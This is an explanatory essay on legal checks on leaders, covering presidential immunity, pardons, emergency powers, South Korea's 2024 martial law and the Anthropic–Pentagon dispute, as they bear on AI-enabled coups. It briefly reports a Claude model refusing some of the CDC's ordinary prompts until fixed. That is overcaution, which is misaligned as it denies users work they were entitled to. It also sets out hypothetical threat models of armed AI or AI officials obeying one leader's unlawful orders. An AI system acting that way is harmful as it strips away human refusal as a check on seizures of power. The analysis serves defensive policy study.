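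The Supreme Court's *Trump v. United States* (2024) gave him most of what he wanted, by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts divided a president's conduct into three kinds:

- **Core acts** use powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone, such as granting pardons, dismissing senior executive officials and recognising foreign governments. Immunity is absolute. Roberts reasoned that if Congress can't restrict a power, it can't make using the power a crime either.
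- **Other official acts** include everything out to the "outer perimeter" of the job, unless the act is plainly beyond the president's authority. Immunity is at least presumptive. Prosecutors can overcome it only by showing that the charge would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch. The Court left open whether immunity here is absolute too.
- **Private acts** have no immunity.

In *The Supreme Court's Presidential Immunity Decision*, Gluck, Han and Pompilio (2024) considered the test for overcoming the presumption nearly as significant as the presumption itself. The test is hard to meet because prosecutors must show *no* danger of intrusion, and almost any trial of a former president over official decisions might make the next president more cautious.

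Two further rules make it easier for an act to count as official. Judges may not consider the president's motive, and they may not treat an act as unofficial just because it broke a law that applies to everyone. A president who orders an investigation to ruin a rival therefore has the same immunity as one who orders it because the rival looks guilty.

The Court also limited the evidence prosecutors can use. Even when they charge a purely private crime, they can't use testimony or private records from the president or advisers to probe an immune official act. They can use the public record to show that the act happened, and in a bribery case they can also show what the president asked for or received. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with most of the ruling, rejected this part because she thought it would hamstring bribery prosecutions. A former president can also appeal on immunity before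 trial. In Trump's case, that dispute lasted until four months before the election that ended the prosecution.

Roberts applied these rules to only some of the charges. Trump's talks with the Justice Department were core acts and absolutely immune, even if the investigations he wanted were shams. His pressure on Pence was presumptively immune. The Court sent the false electors and the public statements back to the trial judge. Barrett thought arranging false electors was plainly private, since a president has no legal role in choosing electors. The trial judge never ruled on these questions because Smith dropped the case, so the limits of immunity remain largely untested.

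The Supreme Court did reject one of Trump's arguments, that a former president can be prosecuted only if the Senate first convicted him after impeachment. The Court reasoned that, under this rule, a president who hid a crime until the end of the term could never be prosecuted.

### Seal Team 6 and the majority's answer

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the ruling would protect a president who ordered the navy's Seal Team 6 to assassinate a political rival, organised a military coup to stay in power, or took a bribe for a pardon. She also imagined a president who vows in an official speech to stop a rival whatever it takes, and then hires a private hitman. The murder would be a private act, but she said prosecutors couldn't use the speech to prove intent.

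Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that although the Constitution may let a president remove an attorney general for any reason, the question is whether the president may do so by poisoning the attorney general.

Roberts accused the dissenters of "fear mongering on the basis of extreme hypotheticals". He thought it more likely that each new president would prosecute the last one, until no president dared to act boldly. He argued that the law against conspiring to defraud the United States, for example, is so broad that a prosecutor could use it against any president who had enforced drug or immigration laws too weakly. That law is also probably the most useful charge against a secret plot by AI executives because it is so broad, but its breadth makes it easy to abuse against a former president.

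The majority never explained why the dissenters' examples were wrong. A decent answer to the assassination example is that no law or constitutional power lets a president have an American politician killed at home, so the order would be plainly beyond the president's authority. But a president could describe the target as a terrorist or the leader of a rebellion, and judges who can't ask about motive would find it harder to reject that description.

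### Scholars for and against

*The Presidential Immunity Decision* (Delahunty and Yoo, 2024) defends the ruling but concedes that the historical evidence points the other way. Alexander Hamilton, for example, wrote in 1788 that a president removed by impeachment would still be liable to ordinary prosecution. Delahunty and Yoo base their defense on what the job requires. In 2011 President Obama ordered a drone strike in Yemen that killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen who supported al-Qaeda. They argue that a hostile successor might have charged Obama over the strike, and that a president making such a decision should think only of the public interest. In their view, impeachment, congressional investigations, the press, and a president's wish for re-election or a good reputation would still deter crime.

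*Trump v. United States* has many critics, and *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States*, a 2026 essay in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, collects their main arguments. The Constitution gives members of Congress immunity for their speeches but gives presidents none. Past presidents also acted as if they could be prosecuted. Gerald Ford pardoned Nixon because Nixon might otherwise have stood trial, and Clinton agreed the day before he left office to pay a fine and give up his law licence for a time to avoid prosecution.

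This evidence seriously weakens the claim that presidents need immunity to do their job, because earlier presidents did it without any clear promise of immunity. The best reply is that no prosecutor charged a former president until 2023, so the risk of prosecution was remote for earlier presidents but would have been real for later ones without immunity.

For AI-enabled coups, the more important dispute is whether the ruling also protects people who carry out a president's orders. Several scholars, including the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, take comfort that it protected only presidents, because an official who has to break the law for the president could still go to prison and might refuse. Morrison (2025) disagrees in *All The President's Men*, arguing that if Congress can't restrict a power that belongs to the president alone, it can't restrict the officials who exercise it on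 the president's behalf. Officials who ran a sham investigation on the president's orders would then be as immune as the president.

No court has decided whether Goldsmith or Morrison is right. But even under Goldsmith's position, this check depends on human officials doing the work. The threat of prison would not deter an AI system that replaced them, so a president who used one could escape the check even if no judge accepted Morrison's reading.

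### How the government has used the ruling

The ruling concerned criminal trials, but Trump's lawyers have used it to argue for wider powers. Dwyer (2026) reviewed 29 emergency applications that the administration had made to the Supreme Court since January 2025 for the American network ABC, in *After sweeping SCOTUS presidential immunity ruling, Trump wields it broadly*. Nearly a third cited Roberts's opinion, at least 21 times in total. The lawyers used it to claim that the president can dismiss officials, act on immigration and trade without review, and send troops to help with domestic law enforcement.

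By April 2026 the justices had often sided with Trump but had never cited the ruling as a reason. They also rejected two claims that relied on it, one over the wrongful deportation of Kilmar Abrego Garcia and the other over a lower court's block on sending the National Guard to Chicago.

Those defeats are consistent with the reading in *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States*. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power. Roberts cited the case with approval in *Trump*, so the essay concludes that judges can still annul an unlawful order even if nobody can prosecute the president for giving it.

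The ruling may have had more effect on criminal investigations, which Roberts placed under the president's exclusive control. Dwyer reports that Trump has personally told officials whom to investigate and has pushed for indictments of opponents, including the former FBI director James Comey. A leader with cheap AI labour could carry out this kind of selective prosecution on a much larger scale. Such attempts sometimes fail, as when prosecutors could not get an indictment of six Democratic members of Congress who had reminded soldiers that they could refuse unlawful orders.

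### The test acts applied to a president

The table shows how an American judge might treat a president's version of each test act after the president leaves office. These are predictions, because no court has decided a similar case.

| Test act | A president's version | Likely immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Covert favouritism | An agency's chatbot secretly favours the president | Presumptive, but none if the president's campaign arranged it |
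| Reserving the strongest AI | The White House keeps a model for itself on security grounds | Presumptive, if there is any crime to charge |
| Misleading overseers | The president lies to the public about either of these | Presumptive for most speeches, none for campaign speeches |
| Armed AI under one person | Military systems obey only the president | Absolute or presumptive |
| Emergency decree or postponed election | The president claims a legal power to do it | Presumptive for a decree that a statute arguably allows, probably none for moving an election, since Congress sets the date |
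| Force to keep office | Troops stop the winner from taking over | Disputed before the term ends, none afterwards |

Armed AI is the most worrying case. If a president ordered the Defense Department to adopt armed drones that accept commands only from the president and don't check whether those commands are lawful, the order would look official because the president commands the armed forces. A judge therefore couldn't ask whether the president was preparing a coup.

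Immunity would be absolute if this is a core act, and Delahunty and Yoo count military command among the core powers. The opinion is less clear. Roberts listed command among the president's duties, but the powers he described as exclusive were others, such as pardons and removals. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces and decide what to fund, so control over weapons looks shared. The Chicago decision also suggests that the justices think courts can review some orders to troops, although it concerned blocking a deployment, not punishing anyone. If control over weapons is shared, immunity is presumptive, and Congress could require military AI to refuse unlawful commands. Such a law might be unconstitutional if control is exclusive.

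Immunity might not matter at this stage, because giving the order may not be a crime. But suppose the president then uses the drones to stay in office. The Constitution ends a president's term at noon on 20 January, and a former president can't perform official acts, so prosecutors could charge whatever happened after noon. If the order for the drones was immune, though, they couldn't use advisers' testimony about why the president wanted them, and proving that the president had planned what happened would be much harder. They could bring the case only if the plot had failed.

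A company leader who put armed AI under their own command would have none of these defences. Prosecutors could use emails about the plan as evidence.

### Can a president pardon himself?

The Constitution lets the president pardon federal crimes "except in Cases of Impeachment". It does not specify whether presidents can pardon themselves, and no president has tried. Supporters of a self-pardon power point out that the text contains only two limits, the restriction to federal crimes and the exception for impeachment. Trump claimed in 2018 that he had an absolute right to pardon himself.

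Four days before Nixon resigned in August 1974, the Justice Department concluded in a memorandum that he couldn't pardon himself, because nobody may be a judge in their own case. It added that a president could instead declare a temporary inability to serve, let the vice president take over and grant the pardon, and then resume office or resign.

A pardon wouldn't cover state crimes, and a president may not need one personally, given the immunity for official acts. The undisputed power to pardon helpers probably matters more. A president can promise pardons to company leaders as well as officials, which is a better offer than the lighter sentences prosecutors can offer for testimony.

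### Foreign and international courts

International law also protects sitting leaders. In 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdoulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, over speeches that allegedly incited massacres. Congo sued Belgium at the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. In *Arrest Warrant* (2002), the court ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant. It held that sitting foreign ministers, like heads of state and government, have complete immunity from criminal trial in other countries' courts, even for war crimes.

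The court named four situations in which such a person can still face trial:

1. Their own country's courts try them.
2. Their own country gives up the immunity.
3. They have left office, and the case concerns private acts or acts before or after their term.
4. An international court with jurisdiction tries them.

France's highest court applied the same principle in July 2025, when it annulled a warrant for Bashar al-Assad over chemical attacks in Syria because he was president when judges issued it. Judges could issue a new one because he had lost power in December 2024.

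The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals. Under Article 27 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, being a head of state is no defence and immunity doesn't stop a trial. The ICC has no police force, so it depends on governments to make arrests.

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity in Gaza. When he visited Hungary in April 2025, Hungary had a duty to arrest him as a member of the court, but it received him with honours and announced that it would leave the court. Mongolia had also failed to arrest Vladimir Putin in 2024.

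Police arrested Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, in Manila in March 2025 on an ICC warrant for murder as a crime against humanity, over killings in his campaign against drugs. They sent him to The Hague the same day. The judges refused to release him before trial, and in February 2026 they held a hearing on whether to confirm the charges. When he was arrested, he had been out of office for almost three years, and his family had fallen out with his successor.

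The ICC would also be of little use against most AI-enabled coups. It can try genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, but not the seizure of power itself, so a self-coup without mass violence would be outside its jurisdiction. The United States, China, Russia and Israel aren't members, and the court can usually try their citizens only for crimes committed in a member's territory.

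Unlike a visiting president, who can't be arrested, a company leader has no immunity abroad. In August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris.

### What presidents face that founders don't

The comparison so far suggests that company leaders answer to more law than presidents do, but a president's power ends on a fixed date without anyone having to prove misconduct. American presidents must win re-election after four years to stay in office, and the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have no term limit, and the other shareholders can't vote them out.

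Impeachment is a weak check on a US president. A majority of the House of Representatives can impeach a president, but removal needs two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can always prevent it. The Senate has never convicted a president. In February 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Trump over the Capitol attack, ten too few. The threat of removal can work without a vote, as when Nixon resigned after leading members of his own party told him he would lose.

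Prime ministers are easier to remove than American presidents. A simple majority of the House of Commons can bring down a British government, and the governing party can replace its leader before it comes to a vote there. Liz Truss lasted 49 days as prime minister in 2022. Her position was a bit like that of a chief executive with an independent board, while an American president is closer to a founder whose special voting shares expire after eight years.

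Courts can also cancel a leader's orders, and leaders in established democracies usually comply, as Truman did when he gave back the steel mills he had seized. This can be faster than a prosecution, and immunity doesn't prevent it. But judges need people to carry out their decisions. If a ministry's AI systems carried out the president's orders but not the courts' decisions, a court order might have no effect.

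Many countries also give their leaders less immunity than the United States does. The London police fined Boris Johnson in 2022, while he was prime minister, for attending a party that broke his own pandemic rules. Israel put Netanyahu, its sitting prime minister, on trial for bribery and fraud in 2020. South Korea's constitution protects a sitting president from prosecution except for insurrection or treason, and prosecutors charged Yoon Suk Yeol under that exception in January 2025 over his declaration of martial law. It seems sensible to protect a president from petty cases but still allow prosecution for insurrection, the charge that matters most here.

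### Former leaders in court

Prosecuting former leaders is quite common. *Prosecuting Heads of State* (Lutz and Reiger, 2009) counts about 65 former heads of state or government prosecuted for serious human rights or financial crimes since 1990. A later Axios count found that nearly 80 countries had prosecuted or jailed a former leader since 2000. These figures show that many leaders face legal danger after leaving office, but not how many of the guilty escape. They also include both fair trials and the revenge by successors that Roberts feared.

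In September 2025 a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro of plotting a coup to stay in power after he lost the 2022 election, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. He began serving the sentence that November, and within a month Congress had passed a bill to shorten it. The prosecution relied on testimony from his former aide and from military commanders he had asked for support, which the heads of the army and the air force had refused to give.

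American rules might have kept much of that evidence from a jury, since a president's meetings with military commanders look official. The case also depended on the commanders, because if Bolsonaro had commanded soldiers who couldn't refuse, the coup might have succeeded and there might have been no trial.

On 30 November 2026, a Paris appeals court upheld Nicolas Sarkozy's five-year sentence for criminal conspiracy over seeking money from Muammar Gaddafi's Libya for his 2007 presidential campaign. The judge ruled out sending him to prison immediately, according to The Irish Times' *Paris court upholds Sarkozy’s conspiracy conviction, finds him not guilty of corruption* (2026). Rose (2026) reported in *Sarkozy’s five-year jail term over Libya funding scandal upheld by appeals court* that his lawyer promised to go to France's highest court. Sarkozy had already spent 20 days in prison in 2025.

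His conviction is strong evidence that a former president can go to prison, but weaker evidence that a president can go to prison for abusing the office, because the conspiracy took place before he became president. The French constitution permanently protects presidents from ordinary courts for acts they perform as president, much as *Trump v. United States* does.

### One-party states

Almost none of these checks works in a one-party state. In China, the top post in the Communist Party has no fixed term limit. The state presidency had a two-term limit until March 2018, when the legislature abolished it by 2,958 votes to two. The party chooses the candidates for the top offices, and courts work under its leadership, so no judge can annul the leader's orders or try him. Russia holds elections and has several parties, but a 2020 law gives its former presidents lifelong protection from prosecution.

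Colleagues sometimes remove leaders in these systems. In 1964, other Soviet leaders called Nikita Khrushchev back from holiday to a meeting in Moscow and forced him out. That check depends on the army and security services siding with the colleagues, so it could disappear if AI systems that obeyed only the leader took over the work of those forces.

The law doesn't protect leaders who lose power struggles, either. Zhao Ziyang, who led China's Communist Party until 1989, opposed using the army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The party removed him, and he spent the last 15 years of his life under house arrest without a trial.

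## Count the emergency powers, including those used on AI companies

A president who acts under a valid emergency power doesn't need immunity, because the act is legal. The US Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, so nearly all of them come from statutes. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein, who works on national security law at the Brennan Center, contrasts this with countries whose constitutions let a head of state suspend rights by declaring an emergency. American statutes can't override constitutional rights, but Goitein still thinks some of the powers are sweeping and easy to abuse.

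### How a national emergency works

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because presidents had left old emergencies running for decades. Four were still in force at the time, and the oldest dated from 1933. Under the act, an emergency goes through these steps:

1. The president declares it, publishes the declaration and notifies Congress. The act doesn't define an emergency, and nobody has to approve the declaration.
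2. The president names the statutes to be used. A declaration unlocks powers in 137 provisions, by Goitein's count. They include powers to take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval and control domestic transport.
3. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. There is no limit on renewals.
4. Congress can end it early by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

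Roughly 50 national emergencies were in force in 2026. The oldest is from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it. Most of the others support sanctions on foreign governments, companies or people, so the total is a poor measure of how much power a president is using at home.

Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a simple majority of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can't change the law without sending the change to the president. Diamond (2026) explains in *One Emergency After Another* that ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two-thirds of both houses, which Diamond considers effectively impossible.

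In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to get money for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress refused to give him all he wanted. Both houses voted to end the emergency, the Senate by 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds needed. If every senator votes, 34 of them can sustain a veto and keep an emergency going, the same number that can prevent a president's removal after impeachment.

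Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, according to Goitein, compared with 11 in President Biden's four years. Diamond counted orders that contain the word "emergency", leaving out those based on the main sanctions law, and found that Trump had issued about as many in one year as any recent predecessor had in a whole presidency. Diamond thinks this count misses a lot, though it could also include orders that do very little.

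Biden, like Trump, stretched these powers. He tried to use the pandemic emergency to cancel more than $400 billion of student debt, but the Supreme Court blocked him in 2023.

### What judges will check

Judges usually treat whether an emergency is real as a political question and won't decide it, though they will decide whether a statute grants the power the president claims. Diamond points out that this leaves a gap, since nearly 100 of the provisions unlocked by an emergency declaration set no condition except the declaration itself.

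*Learning Resources v. Trump* is the most important recent case. It concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the main sanctions law. IEEPA lets the president investigate, block, regulate or prohibit many kinds of foreign transactions after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from abroad.

In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and put tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over the trade deficit and announced tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every country. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs before. Learning Resources, which makes educational toys, and other importers sued.

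On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Trump. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains the reasoning. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports, but the majority found no other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. IEEPA lists eight other verbs alongside "regulate", such as "block" and "prohibit", and none of them concerns raising money. If "regulate" were broad enough to cover tariffs, most of those verbs would be redundant.

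Of the six justices in the majority, Chief Justice Roberts and two others also relied on the *major questions doctrine*, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress for actions of extraordinary importance. Justice Kagan and two others thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough. Justice Kavanaugh, for the three dissenters, replied that a tariff is a normal way to regulate imports, and that Congress had passed IEEPA soon after another court approved tariffs under similar wording.

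This was a defeat for a president on a policy he cared about, but it had limits. Lower courts had let the tariffs continue during the case, so importers paid them for about a year. The justices didn't decide whether a trade deficit is an emergency. Within hours, Trump announced new tariffs under a different statute, which caps them at 15% and 150 days unless Congress agrees to more.

The ruling also doesn't help an AI company much. IEEPA lets a president block or prohibit foreign transactions, so a president could probably use it to stop an American AI company from selling to foreign customers or taking foreign investment. The company's best defence might be IEEPA's exception for "informational materials". In 2020 judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked Trump's IEEPA orders against TikTok. A chatbot's answers seem to fit the exception, but it's much less clear that a model's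 weights do.

Some judges do look at the facts. In 2025 a judge appointed by Trump blocked him from deploying the National Guard in Portland, Oregon, because Trump's account of the protests there was "simply untethered to the facts". Diamond wants judges to do this more often by demanding evidence when a president's stated reason looks false. That would help in slow disputes about energy or trade, but less in a crisis that lasts only a few days, when judges have little time to collect evidence and good reason to fear getting it wrong.

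### The Insurrection Act

The Insurrection Act doesn't depend on the National Emergencies Act at all. It is a set of laws from between 1792 and 1874 that lets the president use soldiers inside the United States, which a law of 1878 otherwise mostly forbids. There are three main grounds:

- A state asks for help against an insurrection.
- Rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts.
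- Violence or conspiracy deprives people of their rights and the state doesn't protect them, or obstructs federal law.

The president must first order the people involved to disperse. The law sets no deadline for withdrawing the troops and requires no vote in Congress. In 1827 the Supreme Court held that the president alone judges whether conditions justify calling out the militia. Judges can still review what the troops do once they arrive. President George H. W. Bush used the law during the Los Angeles riots of 1992, after California's governor had asked for help. President Johnson used it in 1965 to protect civil rights marchers in Alabama, against the governor's wishes.

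Johnson's use of the law is the best argument for keeping it, because a state government can itself break the law. But the second ground depends heavily on the president's opinion. Some of Trump's allies urged him to invoke the law after he lost the 2020 election, but he didn't.

The Insurrection Act became more important in December 2025, when the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Chicago. He had relied on a law that applies when the "regular forces" can't enforce federal law. The majority thought the phrase probably meant the army, not civilian police. A president would therefore need another legal basis for using the army as police, and the Insurrection Act is the obvious one.

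### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. In March 2020, Trump used this power to order General Motors to make ventilators.

Using this power doesn't require a declared emergency, though declaring one can strengthen other parts of the act. Diamond describes how Trump used his energy emergency to waive the limits on the act's powers to direct investment in American industry.

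Anyone who wilfully refuses a valid order can go to prison for up to a year. Unlike the penalties in the AI safety laws, this one applies to individuals, so a chief executive could be jailed for refusing to supply a government. The executive would have some good defences, however. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. An AI company could argue that its usage rules are regular terms and that a model without them is a different product. But the department could change those regulations.

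### Martial law in South Korea

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which had a majority in the National Assembly, of paralysing the government and siding with North Korea. An army general then issued a decree that banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and placed the media under military control.

South Korea's constitution allows martial law in a war or a similar emergency, but the president must lift it if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it. Soldiers and police went to the Assembly building to prevent that vote. Members climbed over fences to get in, while staff blocked the corridors with furniture. At about 1 a.m., roughly two and a half hours after the announcement, the 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4.30 a.m.

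The Assembly impeached him on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than it needed. His guards stopped investigators from arresting him on 3 January 2025, but a much larger police operation succeeded on 15 January. The Constitutional Court voted eight to none on 4 April to remove him from office.

Prosecutors charged Yoon under the insurrection exception to his immunity. At his trial, the commander of the special forces testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out of the Assembly, which Yoon denied. On 19 February 2026 a court in Seoul convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. His former defence minister received 30 years. Prosecutors had asked for a death sentence for Yoon, and both sides appealed. The judges treated sending troops to stop the Assembly from working as central to the crime, so the declaration alone might not have been enough.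 In January another court had sentenced Yoon to five years in a separate case, mainly for obstructing his arrest.

This is about the fastest and most complete legal response to a self-coup on record. South Korea's rule for ending martial law is much better than the American rule for ending a national emergency, because a simple majority of the National Assembly is enough and the president has no veto.

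But the rule worked only because members could vote. The Constitutional Court credited citizens who resisted, and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Some troops hardly tried to clear the building. Robots that followed orders exactly might have kept the members out.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government's most aggressive action against an AI company began as a dispute over a contract. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

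The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms allowed work such as offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written for.

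On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier that might sabotage its systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

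Amodei refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the changeover. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, he formalized the designation under two statutes.

The government had serious reasons. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the government, wrote that the department would depend on a black box made by a hostile company, which might disable or alter the model in the middle of an operation. He said Anthropic had wanted the military to call for permission when it needed an exception, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued on behalf of the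 America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, that a vendor can refuse the government's business but shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument, since voters have no power to remove Amodei as they can a president.

Anthropic's reply was mostly about facts. Once the department has a Claude model on its own systems, the company can't change the model, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Amodei had also told the department that he had no objection to the operation.

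### Rulings in two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth used two statutes. One case went to Lin in San Francisco. The other went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction over the second statute.

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the ban, writing that it appeared "designed to punish" the company (quoted in Tillman 2026, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*). On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military purchases during a war (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). Both rulings could stand because they concerned different designations, but contractors had to work out what they could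 still buy.

On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Its only remaining argument was that officials didn't trust the company.

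Lin also thought the government's behaviour didn't fit its stated fear. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Agencies later began using Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but not to try to ruin one for criticising it.

Michael then said on social media that the company was still a supply-chain risk, as reported in the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was right that the designation before the D.C. Circuit was still in force.

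On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains the disagreement. The statute in Lin's case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in Washington covers anyone who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority held that the Washington statute covers conduct without bad intent, since "manipulate" can mean to control something skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile people. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce its contract.

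I think Henderson had the better argument. A saboteur hides what he is doing, whereas Anthropic had put its restrictions in a contract that the department signed. But the majority had a practical point, because a restriction can disrupt a military operation even if the supplier means well.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's early injunction was also still open in October,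 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. So the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of purchases covered by the surviving designation, but Lin's judgment blocks the wider ban.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The government had more immediate success with export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. A June executive order had called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, argues that the result was a licensing system in practice.

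Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, which is a reasonable aim for AI, since a model that can break into computers is useful to a hostile state. But sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. A company that sells to the public online can't easily exclude every foreign user, so an export restriction can turn into a ban on release.

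These controls rest on a permanent 2018 statute. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Congress exempted the department's decisions from the usual rules for challenging a government agency, which leaves companies with little except constitutional claims. Anthropic lost the use of its best models for 19 days. Lin took 17 days to issue even a temporary ruling on the Pentagon's ban, although both sides were hurrying.

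### Emergency powers and ordinary ones

None of the powers the government used or threatened to use on Anthropic in these disputes needed a declared national emergency.

| Power | Needs a declared emergency? | Use on AI companies in these disputes |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Yes | None |
| Insurrection Act | No | None |
| Defense Production Act | No, though a declaration lifts some limits | Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it |
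| Choosing what agencies buy | No | Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, and Lin ruled against the ban |
| Supply-chain exclusion | No | Lin cancelled one designation, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other |
| Export controls | No | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days |

The Defense Production Act is the closest to an emergency power because Congress wrote it for wartime mobilisation. The others are ordinary tools for buying goods and controlling trade, although the supply-chain law has an urgent procedure that lets the department act before hearing the company's side. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment notes that the department could have ended the relationship through normal procurement.

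A list of emergency powers therefore understates what a president can do to an AI company. But the D.C. Circuit did give the war as a reason for not interfering in its April decision, so a president can get some of the deference that judges give in an emergency without declaring one.

### What an executive has instead

An AI company's leader can't declare an emergency, seize a factory or send in troops. The nearest equivalents are contracts, terms of service and control over who gets access.

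Their strength depends mostly on where the model runs. If the customer runs it, as the Pentagon did, the company has only the customer's promise to follow the terms, and may never learn that the customer has broken it. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can close an account in minutes. It can also train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the CDC, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic fixed the problem. Nobody meant to obstruct the agency, but a company's general policy had still overridden a government office's wishes.

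Company leaders have refused states before. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Neither company needed a court's permission to make these decisions, though both affected what an army could do.

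Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. That would be fair if Claude had no substitute, but by his own account the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break. Refusing to sell to a government that can buy elsewhere is ordinary commercial freedom and doesn't force anyone to act, whereas a state can force people to act and punish them for refusing, as the US government punished Anthropic.

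A company's refusal to supply a government could become something like an emergency power if the company had a far better model than anyone else, or if an army had built its weapons around a single supplier. The company's leader could then weaken a country's defences overnight, and would probably risk nothing worse than a lawsuit for breach of contract. The Defense Production Act partly addresses this threat, since a US president could order the company to resume supplies. The order wouldn't work quickly if only the company's staff knew how to run the model, and the Act wouldn't help smaller countries that depend on a foreign supplier.

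Presidents can also use a company's control over access to its services for their own purposes. In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to sanction the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported that Khan then lost access to his Microsoft email, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court.

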